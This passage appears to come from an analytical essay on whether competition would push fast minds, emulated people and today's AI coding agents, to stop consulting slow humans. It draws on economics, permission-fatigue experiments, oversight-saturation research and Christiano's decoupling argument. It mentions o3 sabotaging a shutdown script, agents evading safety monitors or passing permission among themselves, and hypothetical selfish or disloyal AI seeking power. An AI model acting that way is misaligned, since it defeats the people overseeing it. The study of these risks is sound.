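In France between 1979 and 1998, the number of new cooperatives each year averaged 16 percent of the number already operating, compared with 12 percent for all firms. Both groups had a closure rate of 11 percent, so cooperatives grew by 5 percent a year and firms in general by 1 percent. At those rates, cooperatives' share of all firms would double in about 18 years, but they stayed rare because they started from so few. The advantage had disappeared in Pérotin's figures for 1993 to 2009, where both founding rates were 10 percent.

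Pérotin also reports that people start more cooperatives in places and industries that already have some. Would-be founders can see from existing cooperatives that the idea works, and local banks have experience of lending to them. A practice that spreads by example can stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common, or it can never get started.

When minds run as software, copying an existing team takes the place of founding a new one. A team that consults the public could be viable and still be rare if nobody pays for more copies of it. Funders might refuse because they wrongly believe consultation is expensive, and there would then be few consulting teams whose results could correct them.

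A group of firms can also survive and still lose share in a growing economy. Among the Uruguayan firms that stayed open, employment grew faster in conventional firms, although these started smaller, and small firms tend to grow faster. Pérotin notes that when business improves, cooperatives raise pay more than they hire, which benefits their members but doesn't help cooperatives become dominant.

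### Workers on company boards

Many European countries require larger companies to give employees some seats on the board, an arrangement called codetermination. Critics predicted that workers would use their seats to take money out of the firm and that investors would leave.

A change in German law allowed economists to test the effects of giving workers seats on company boards. Corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on the board that supervises management, while smaller corporations founded later did not. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report that the requirement had no detectable effect on wages and that the firms subject to it had, if anything, slightly more capital. When Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991, wages rose slightly and labour productivity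 rose more. A French reform of 2015 had similar results, even though French employers and workers get on much worse.

Employers don't act as if rules on worker representation cost them much. Jäger and colleagues cite studies from Germany, Norway and Finland that looked for firms keeping their workforce just below the size at which the rules apply. The studies didn't find the clustering below the threshold that more costly regulations produce. Jäger and colleagues also examined ten national reforms and found no effect on growth in wages, productivity or income per person, although comparisons between so few countries are imprecise.

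The main reason for these mild results may be that worker representatives have little power, so the people in charge can ignore them. Shareholders can nearly always outvote them. Fewer than 5 percent of Finnish representatives believe they can affect strategic decisions, and Swedish managing directors describe worker representatives as completely inactive when boards discuss strategy. Managers often present a plan to representatives after making up their minds.

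There is less evidence about stronger rights, and it is less reassuring. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, although shareholders keep a casting vote. Jäger and colleagues mention a study that found lower stock market values in these companies than in those where workers had a third of the seats. They point out that if this parity reduced their value, firms would have a strong reason to stay below 2,000 employees, but firms don't seem to do so.

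Jäger and Schoefer think the design of worker participation matters. Arrangements that let workers and managers exchange information, without giving workers a formal share in decisions, seem to raise productivity and make jobs more stable. A fast team could probably consult the public on those terms and stay competitive, but the public would have no way to stop the team.

### Democracy and economic growth

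Voters can remove a government, which gives them more power than most worker representatives have. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied countries that became or stopped being democracies between 1960 and 2010. Countries often democratise during an economic crisis, so comparing their incomes before and after can mislead. They therefore compared countries whose incomes had followed similar paths before the change. They found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20 percent over the following 25 years, apparently through more investment and better schooling and health.

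Spread over 25 years, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. So on average democracy didn't slow these countries' growth, and probably raised it. But countries rarely cease to exist because they grow slowly, so the result doesn't show how democracies would fare under the kind of competition that eliminates firms. Democratic governments also make most decisions without asking voters first, and answer for the results at the next election, perhaps four years later. A team with a speed factor of 1,000 would live through 4,000 subjective years between elections.

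### Decision speed in fast-moving industries

Research on business decisions addresses delay more directly. Management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) examined eight microcomputer firms while their products and competitors were changing quickly. The firms that made strategic decisions faster also performed better.

Surprisingly, the fast teams used more information than the slow teams and compared more alternatives at once. Their leaders asked colleagues for advice and relied especially on one or two experienced ones. The team tried to agree, and if it couldn't, the responsible executive decided. Slow teams tended to wait for consensus or for a deadline. A study of eight firms can't establish cause and effect, but it suggests that waiting for everyone to agree takes more time than asking everyone's opinion.

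Baum and Wally's *Strategic Decision Speed and Firm Performance* (2003) used a much larger sample, following 318 chief executives and their firms from 1996 to 2000. It found that faster strategic decisions predicted higher growth and profit later. Better-run firms may do everything faster, including deciding, so some of this link may not come from speed itself. Still, the study is the clearest evidence here that delay may harm firms.

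The delays in such studies are short by the standards of fast minds. Suppose one firm takes a year to make a decision that its rival makes in three months. If a team running at 1,000 times human speed waited one day for the public to answer a question, it would experience a wait of 1,000 days, longer than the slower firm took to make its whole decision.

### When everyone thinks at the same speed

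Workers think as fast as their managers, and voters as fast as their ministers, so evidence from cooperatives and democracies shows more about the benefits of consulting people than about the drawbacks of waiting for a very slow answer. If a board met every three months of a fast team's subjective time, it would meet about every two hours and ten minutes in real time, day and night. Ordinary people couldn't follow its business, let alone vote on it.

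The benefits don't all carry over either, because cooperatives and company boards consult the people who do the work. Members of a cooperative may work harder because they share the profits, and they can see whether their colleagues are slacking. They also know things about the job that managers need to know. People outside an accelerated team don't do its work and would probably understand less of it every day. They can still say what they want from the research and notice harm that the team has overlooked. They can also refuse to fund or trust a team that ignores them, but then consulting them helps the team only because they have something it needs.

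The evidence supports democracy within a fast team more than consultation with a slow public. A thousand copies running at the same speed could debate and vote as members of a cooperative do. They might govern themselves well but still exclude everyone else from their decisions.

### Government among emulations

Hanson expects politics among emulations to be less democratic than ours in some ways. He thinks strong central rulers would be more practical because they could run faster than their subjects. Emulations would tend to cluster at certain speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below, so a ruler one cluster above the citizens would have about eight days to think for each of theirs. Rulers could also fill the posts that require the most trust with short-lived copies of themselves. They would then no longer need to rely on other people, which is one of the oldest limits on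 a dictator.

Emulated citizens would have some new protections. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer that two emulations can use to settle a question involving a secret. Each puts a copy of itself inside, which a biological human could not do. The ruler's copy explains the secret reasons for a decision, and the citizen's copy judges them. The safe outputs only a yes or no, and then both copies end. The citizen learns whether she would have agreed with the decision, but doesn't learn the secret.

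Hanson thinks that giving each emulation one vote would work badly. A clan could gain votes by making more copies. If running a mind costs $1,000 per subjective year, running an extra copy for an hour costs about 11 cents, so a clan could add a million votes to an election for about $114,000.

Because a mind's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, weighting votes by speed would prevent a clan from gaining votes by replacing one fast mind with many slow copies for the same total cost. Hanson considers the system feasible but says it would require intrusive monitoring. Officials would presumably have to know how fast every mind had been running and for how long, or clans could gain votes by renting extra hardware for polling day.

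Hanson expects that even if votes were honest, shifting coalitions of clans would dominate the politics of firms and cities, and lobbying and policy changes would be costly. He suggests that competitive clans and cities might instead commit to decision markets, in which speculators bet on what would happen if a government made a particular decision. The government would choose whichever option speculators expected to bring the most profit or long-term influence. Speculators would have a reason to find out what the public wanted only if it affected profit or influence.

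Speed-weighted voting would also give faster minds a larger share of the public vote. If biological humans voted under the same rule, each would have one vote, and an emulation running 1,000 times faster would have 1,000. Ten million such emulations could match the votes of ten billion biological humans.

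## Are fast AI agents under the same pressure?

AI agents are the closest thing in today's economy to fast workers who answer to slow people. An agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and observes the result. Most of the evidence about agents comes from programming, where many stop to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file.

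If an agent takes five seconds over each command and the user takes ten seconds to read and approve it, a hundred commands take 25 minutes instead of about eight. If the user goes to bed, the work stops at the next request until morning. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) mentions a 25-hour run of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which is longer than a user could reasonably stay awake to approve every step. These waits follow the same formula as the delays for a team of emulations, though they are far shorter than 1,000 subjective days.

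Employers add to the pressure because they measure output. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes internal documents in which Meta aimed to have agents assist with 55 percent of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports that AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024 and later 75 percent. Google's developers still review that code, but a manager can count code changes much more easily than careful reviews.

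### Reviewers who stop reviewing

A permission request protects people only if someone thinks about it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that working with agents wears away the abilities people need to supervise them.

The argument starts with an overloaded user, who has to pursue their own goal, judge each proposed action and foresee its consequences while the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People in this position take shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time they do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill they would need to spot a mistake. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a more capable machine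 leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

Developers often train agents using people's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and plans that look simple, even if nobody intends it to. Those summaries and plans then make the next user less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research on automation, but their evidence about agents is newer and consists partly of developers' accounts of their own boredom. They present the training loop as a possibility. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent prompts them for authority to act, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The distinction is fair, but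 it doesn't show how much skill people lose or how quickly.

The evidence for fatigue is better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but ordinary users of Claude Code also approve nearly all permission requests (97 percent). A single session is too short to show the slower loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

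An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 percent. This weakens the general case for consultation, because stopping for a human took time and added almost no safety. Anthropic sells the product, but the gap is so large that commercial bias seems unlikely to explain all of it.

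Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, but only about 3 percent of its permission requests. People seem to contribute more when an agent asks what it should do than when it asks whether to run the next command. An agent might therefore keep most of the benefit of asking even if it dropped most of its questions.

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would also save time. An agent could finish a whole unit of work before asking for review, and automated checks could handle whatever needs no judgement. Other remedies would take time, such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. A firm that adopted these would spend time that its competitors could save.

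### Many agents, one reviewer

Overload gets worse when one person supervises several agents. Suppose each agent sends 20 requests an hour. A reviewer with three agents has a minute for each request, and a reviewer with 30 agents has six seconds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls the result oversight saturation. Reviewers begin to trust the output, then approve by reflex and eventually disengage. The failure can go unnoticed for a long time, until a serious error gets through.

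More reviewers would help with the volume, but a large group of agents is also hard to understand. The agents divide up the planning and pass work to one another, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. An agent may also treat another agent's request as if a person had authorised it. Reid and colleagues trace this to the way language models trust the instructions they receive. A group of agents can thus pass permission to one another without checking with anyone outside the group.

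Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation has to add reviewers, pause low-priority agents or accept a delay. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would show when oversight had become a formality, but the organisation would still have to decide to slow down.

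### Trust, capability or selection?

People are clearly approving fewer individual actions. This shows selection only if agents that ask less get more use, money or further development because they ask less, and most of the available figures don't measure that.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned off manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40 percent. The longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users were letting existing models do more of what they already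 could.

Growing trust explains this well. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5 percent, so many of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the change may have come from users taking time to find their preferred settings. People who disliked unattended agents may also have quit long before their 750th session, and the figures can't distinguish this selection among users from users changing their minds.

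By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to approve almost anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such workarounds to approval fatigue. These users were avoiding interruptions whether or not they trusted the agent, which creates demand for agents that interrupt less.

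In response to that market, Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and new sessions began using it a week later. The checker examines each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking permission for each action. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes.

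This is the closest any of the figures come to showing selection. Anthropic compared two ways of supervising an agent and gave the one with fewer permission requests to most of its new users. If those requests caused the whole 25 percent difference in output, people who kept them would produce 20 percent less. In today's economy, a firm whose growth fell by 20 percent would take 75 years to halve in size relative to its rivals, whereas Anthropic changed its default in a week. The true effect on output is probably smaller, since keen and productive users may have adopted auto mode first. Anthropic was also selecting a software setting, partly on safety grounds, and the model's values didn't have to change.

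Anthropic also reports that the share of projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. This shows that agent use is growing relative to unaided programming, but agents that constantly asked for permission could have spread in the same way.

### How much do agents still need people?

An AI agent that still needs people's help gains nothing by refusing to consult them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, states that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research process as a whole, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most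 of the laboratory's production code.

The 88 percent figure describes what agents could do and how Google used them at one moment. It can't show selection, because it doesn't compare teams that consult with teams that don't. But it does suggest the pressure is limited, because if seven in eight changes need a person, a rival that tried to work without people would mostly produce worse code.

The limit may not last. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The two accounts are compatible, since AI can help a great deal while people still direct the work.

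METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how much agents can do alone. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and by then public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in less than two years.

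The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

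Time horizons measure capability, not whether users let an agent work for 27 hours without checking it. Users have good reason to check an agent that fails half the time. But longer horizons make selection against consulting people possible, because a team can gain by leaving people out only once its agents can manage without them.

AI agents still perform poorly on tasks where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is therefore still worth waiting for human advice on some questions of judgement, and these are also the ones a public might most want to answer.

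### Natural selection or domestication?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems in general would undergo selection, because they would vary, pass on their features and spread unequally. He was writing before agents were in wide use. He also argued that companies and armies that handed more decisions to AI would move faster than those that kept people involved, so competitors would have to do the same. He expected the systems that spread best to be selfish, meaning they would promote their own spread at others' expense, perhaps through deception or by gaining power.

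The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this process looks more like domestication. Wolves became dogs because people kept the animals they found useful, and developers can likewise keep the AI systems that are docile and obedient. Even ruthless competition between companies might then favour agents that please their buyers. Boudry and Friederich agreed that AI systems would be dangerous if they went feral and began to reproduce without human supervision.

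The change to Claude Code looks like domestication. Anthropic knew what it was choosing, tested it and could reverse the decision. But breeders get the traits they select for, even when those traits make the animal less useful. People who dislike noise, for example, can breed a watchdog that hardly ever barks. Breeders also select on what they can see, so if Mitchell and colleagues are right about training on approval, developers could breed agents that are good at winning approval while believing they were breeding helpful ones. Hendrycks's forecast that companies would remove people from decisions has held up better so far than his forecast of selfish machines.

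### Losing influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that large institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, even if the AI isn't selfish, and any that refuse may lose to competitors. People then have less bargaining power. Losses in one area also spread to others, for example when companies that no longer need many workers lobby the state for laws that suit them.

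On this view, an institution keeps consulting people as long as they contribute something it can't get elsewhere. Google's 88 percent is one rough measure of that contribution. In the experiment with dangerous commands, people contributed almost nothing useful. Developers stopped asking for their input, and the developers' own measurements supported that decision.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that if AI systems do what their users want, people who hold power now can use them to keep it. He was more worried that a few people would gain extreme power than that humanity as a whole would gradually lose control. His objection is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose influence, but ordinary people could lose theirs either way.

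### How agents differ from emulations

In Hanson's economy, lenders and employers decide whom to copy. With agents, a few companies determine how the leading models behave, and customers adjust the rest in the settings. This lets selection act faster, because one decision can reach millions of sessions. It also makes selection easier to stop, since a government could regulate a handful of developers with much less effort than a thousand clans with copies everywhere. Regulation is harder for models with public parameters, which anyone can download and retrain.

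AI agents also inherit habits less reliably than emulations would. A copied emulation would keep any conviction that it ought to ask the public. Running copies of one AI model share the same parameters and vary mainly in the instructions and tools they receive, but developers can drop a habit when they train the next model. Part of an agent's tendency to consult comes from the software around the model. In the applications that Luo and Leon-Garcia describe, a checkpoint in that software pauses the work until a person responds, whether or not the agent would have asked. Any company can add or remove such a checkpoint in an afternoon.

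An employer who wanted emulations that consult would have to find people with that habit or experiment on copies, but AI developers can directly train agents to consult. A widely used commercial agent can have a strong habit of asking. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* cites Anthropic's February study, which found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Training can also spoil the habit. Reid and colleagues advise developers not to reward agents based on the scores that safety monitors give them, because agents might learn to evade the monitors instead of behaving well.

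Emulations would start with a human wish to stay alive, so a clan near subsistence might give up consultation to survive. An AI agent that loses its customers has no comparable motive, as far as anyone knows, so the pressure falls mainly on the company that sells it. However, Palisade Research, a group that tests dangerous behaviour in AI, found signs of something similar in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of mathematics problems. The model may only have been trying to finish the problems, but a strong drive to finish could also make an agent reluctant to stop and ask.

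Buyers reward some kinds of consultation. They want an agent to ask before it deletes a database, and they often reject agents' plans, which suggests that they value being asked about those too. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. But buyers reward agents for consulting them, not the public. A laboratory that uses agents for research gains nothing from one that insists on asking the public whether the research should go ahead, and it could easily switch to one that doesn't.

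The law could supply the missing incentive. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including the ability to step in and override them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that agents don't necessarily fall into that class, and that the Act's oversight rules are a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people. The high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. If METR's trend continues until December 2027, agents will by then be able to complete tasks more than ten times as long as they can now.

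## Could fast minds compete now and consult later?

A fast team falls behind when it has to wait for the public's answer before continuing its work. It would fall behind much less if it could finish the work, keep what it earned and then ask the public what to do with the earnings. Paul Christiano has proposed such an arrangement, which he calls decoupling. It is the main theoretical reply to the claim that competition must gradually weaken the habit of consulting.

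### How decoupling would work

Christiano distinguishes competition from deliberation. People compete when they make money, run political campaigns or fight wars. They deliberate when they learn about the world, talk to one another and work out what they want. He fears that as competition speeds up, it will determine what people end up wanting.

People could prevent this by not competing until they had decided what they want, but they would have to halt any economic activity that might give somebody an advantage later. Decoupling lets the competition continue while keeping its results from influencing what people decide. AI delegates make money for their principals, defend them and shield them from the competition. Once the principals know what they want, they tell the delegates how to use the resources they have gathered.

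An accelerated research team could be such a delegate, with the public as its principals. Suppose the team and a rival each start with $1 million and double their money every month. After a year, each has about $4.1 billion. The public has spent that year debating whether it wants cheaper housing or longer lives. The debate hasn't slowed the team, because the team would have made the same investments either way.

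Most projects also raise questions that can't wait until the end. In the earlier example, a team running at 1,000 times human speed needed 3.65 days for its work and ten more days for ten consultations. The table shows what happens if the team postpones some of those consultations until it has finished the work. The table assumes that all the team's growth comes from such projects and that rivals who never consult double in size every month.

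| Questions that can't wait | Days to finish | Growth handicap | Time to halve relative to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.65 | None | Never |
| 1 | 4.65 | 22 percent | 4.7 months |
| 3 | 6.65 | 45 percent | 2.2 months |
| 10 | 13.65 | 73 percent | 1.4 months |

A team that postpones seven questions out of ten still grows too slowly to compete. It can keep pace only if almost every question can wait, or if most of its growth comes from other activities. If these projects supplied only a tenth of its growth, one urgent question per project would slow its overall growth by about 2 percent, and the team would take almost four years to fall to half its initial size relative to its competitors.

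### Copying a rival's strategy

Decoupling depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, a name that comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

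*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to AI systems whose aims conflict with ours. The assumption is that whatever such an AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence its owners can decide how to use later. An AI that wants only paperclips and a person who wants everyone to be happy can build the same factories and buy the same hardware, and they need to act differently only when they use those resources for their final goals.

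Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher. Suppose such an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as capable as the AI. By symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99 percent.

The argument works better for a majority than for a minority, because a minority can't copy a majority's strategies when they depend on finding allies with shared values. If most fast teams consulted the public, they could match any advantage the others gained by working together, but if only a few did, they couldn't.

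*The strategy-stealing assumption* lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Christiano considers the most important to be that people may not be able to build AI that reliably does what they want, which would leave them without an AI to compete on their behalf. An opponent could also threaten humans with an engineered plague, or manipulate them into wanting something else. People also care about things other than influence, so they may devote less of their resources to gaining it. If an AI with 1 percent of resources spent everything on gaining influence while humans spent a tenth of theirs, its share would rise to about 9 percent. Christiano thinks this kind of advantage would arise only once and wouldn't keep growing.

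He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He also notes that a majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. One reviewer admired the essay and came away persuaded that the assumption is mostly false.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long debated these questions with Christiano, objected in the comments that a delegate who respects its principals' wishes at every step can't use a strategy they don't understand. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that your opponent is taking better positions, but you can't do the same unless you let a program of your own choose your moves.

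Christiano replied that the principals wouldn't have to choose the moves. They could give an instruction such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". This avoids the delay, but the public would give up most of the oversight that consultation was meant to provide. The public would learn what its delegate had done only afterward, and might not understand it even then.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

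In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes failures of the strategy-stealing assumption from races that leave every participant worse off. People often conflate these two problems, which need different solutions.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each hold 50 units of some resource. They compete for another 100 units by using up what they already have, and each receives a share in proportion to the amount it uses. If A uses a units and B uses b, A ends up with

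(50 − a) + 100 × a/(a + b)

When each group makes its best response to the other, both use 25 units. They split the prize equally and finish with 75 units each. If they had agreed to use one unit each, they would still have split the prize equally, and each would have finished with 99.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races like this, because everyone involved wants a way out and better technology may make promises easier to trust. Fast research teams could be in the same position if their members would all rather consult the public but none dares to do so alone.

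Now suppose B wants to expand for its own sake and doesn't care about having anything left over, so it uses all 50 units. A's best response is to use about 21. A then wins 29 units of the prize and B wins the other 71, which leaves A with 59 in total. No agreement to slow down will appeal to B, because it wants to use up resources as fast as possible.

### Advantages that good agents can't copy

Carlsmith called agents like B "locusts", though he later regretted the word and suggested "power maximizer" instead. He imagines one that burns most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for anything would copy that strategy, but it's unclear whether physics would give it an advantage. One commenter thought it about 80 percent likely that defence will be easier than attack in space, in which case others could probably keep most of what they had.

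A team working for the public could imitate a power maximizer for as long as the public let it reinvest everything. It would start to fall behind once the public asked it to spend some of its resources on other things, such as a hospital.

Carlsmith admits that his example is a bit of a cheat, because he can choose the most awkward rival from all possible value systems, and perhaps no real competitor has those values. But he also thinks there is pressure towards them, because agents that come to value money or power for its own sake may gain an edge over agents that see it as a means. A team told to gather influence for others could change in this way if it spent a thousand subjective years on the task.

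Agents that care less about value drift have another advantage, because they can skip checking what their copies and successors will want. A public delegate can't do this, since the arrangement only works if it is willing to hand over its winnings at the end.

Less reflective agents may also get ahead, even when they make mistakes by their own standards. If a profitable strategy causes a great deal of suffering, an agent that never thinks about the suffering won't pause over it. Carlsmith's list also includes willingness to lie and steal, and values that are easier to persuade people to adopt. An audience member pointed out that bad agents can have scruples and weaknesses too, so some of these asymmetries could favour good agents. A habit of stopping to ask the public, by contrast, slows an agent down whatever its rival's values are.

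An agent that cares how things turn out for everyone can be at a disadvantage even if it reasons perfectly. A critic of the strategy-stealing assumption illustrated this with a game in which A wins, B wins, or both lose in a disaster. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the disaster at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

A moves first. It can concede, wait, or gamble on a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of disaster. If A waits, B gets the same three options, and if B waits too, each has an even chance of winning. B would rather gamble, which is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it, than wait, which is worth 1.5. For A, conceding is worth 2 and gambling is worth 1.8, but waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because A can foresee that B would gamble. So A concedes, and B wins without taking any risk.

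A research team that would rather see a careless rival succeed than risk a catastrophe is in A's position. But the result depends heavily on the numbers used in the game, and A would gamble if it valued B's victory at 1 instead of 2.

Carlsmith's remedy is to restrict the competition, for example by forbidding people to create power maximizers or by limiting how far they can expand. He finds this frightening, because an authority strong enough to do it could become tyrannical or prevent people from learning and experimenting. He still thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this restriction. He isn't certain that the result of unrestrained competition would be worthless, since any mind intelligent enough to compete may be conscious, but he doesn't think we should count on that.

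### Will values ever separate from competition?

Decoupling requires delegates that can compete for a very long time and still want what their principals want. Some critics doubt this is possible.

Christiano's patient art lover works as hard as any rival now and leaves the art for later. To do this, it needs an easy way to ensure that its future self, its copies and its successors will still love art, and the critics argue that there may not be one. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power can redesign itself sooner and make copies more freely. Several countries founded colonies that later broke away, but still had enormous influence through them.

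Selection wouldn't favour complete indifference, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it hasn't really passed anything on. The critics expect it to favour intermediate stability, with enough variation for competition to keep shaping values. One of them put the chance that this continues indefinitely at more than 30 percent. That is a personal judgement, but the argument requires only that staying loyal be a modest disadvantage and that the competition last long enough.

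Accelerated teams can check their copies at their own speed, so spending 1 percent of their time on checks reduces their growth by about 1 percent, however fast they run. They could survive a handicap that small for years, even with monthly doublings.

Checking may not always take so little effort. If engineers began to redesign minds, each new design might need new methods of checking, and a rival that skipped the checks would use each improvement first.

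### Which decisions can't wait?

Postponing a decision helps only if the choice stays open and the right people get to make it. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* applies this to colonising space. Leaving the decision to better-informed descendants has option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open. But most future harm may come from indifferent or malicious agents, and leaving the decision to them would be worse than making it ourselves.

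While the public deliberates, a fast delegate lives through many subjective years in which it could stop being loyal. Suppose the public's decision would be worth 60 points if made today and 100 if made after a year of thought, but nothing if the delegate has stopped obeying by then. For a delegate that runs 1,000 times faster than humans, that year lasts 1,000 subjective years. If the delegate has a 99.9 percent chance of staying loyal through each subjective year, it has only a 37 percent chance of staying loyal through all of them. Waiting is then worth 37 points, and the public should decide now. If the yearly chance is 99.99 percent, waiting is worth 90 points, and the public should take the year to think.

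Some actions remove the choice altogether. *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), by the philosopher Caleb, gives the examples of sending microbes to seed life around distant stars and founding independent colonies that can expand further. A research team might face a similar decision when it considers publishing a dangerous method, since nobody can make the method secret again.

Competition sometimes rewards people for taking irreversible actions early. If the first to reach a star gets to keep it, a team that asks permission may find the nearest ones taken. Christiano guesses that a year's delay in colonising space would lose society about a billionth of the total value. If everyone waited, society would therefore lose almost nothing, but a group that waited alone could lose most of its share.

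Other decisions can't wait because they set the terms for later ones. Christiano imagines two people who talk at a comfortable pace while their delegates compete. At the start neither knows who will come out ahead, so both would promise to treat the loser well. By the time they discuss such a promise, one of them may own nearly everything and have no reason to make it. He suggests they could quickly agree on something minimal, such as not looking at the result until they have settled how to share the gains.

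The equivalent for a research team would be to settle, before the work begins, who counts as the public, who will control the results and who can dismiss the team. If the public left these questions for later, it might no longer have the power to answer them.

Consultation about a team's methods can't wait either. Dai pointed out that the most effective way to gain resources might involve running large numbers of suffering minds. If the public would object to how a team creates and ends its spurs, asking at the end of the project is too late for those spurs. The public could set general rules in advance, but it couldn't foresee every method that a fast team might invent.

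That leaves many decisions that can wait, including who should benefit first from a discovery and how to spend the income from it. To test whether a decision can wait, a team could ask whether a year's delay would leave every option available at about the same cost and the same people able to choose. Decisions would usually pass this test if the team held its resources as money or general-purpose hardware, but not if it had put them into a factory that can make only one weapon.

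### Would people deliberate well without competition?

Christiano himself has doubts about freeing deliberation from competition. If people keep their share of resources no matter how badly they reason, a community with absurd beliefs could spend a vast fortune on something nobody would like on reflection. Competition now takes influence away from some of these people, and he admits he is often grateful for that.

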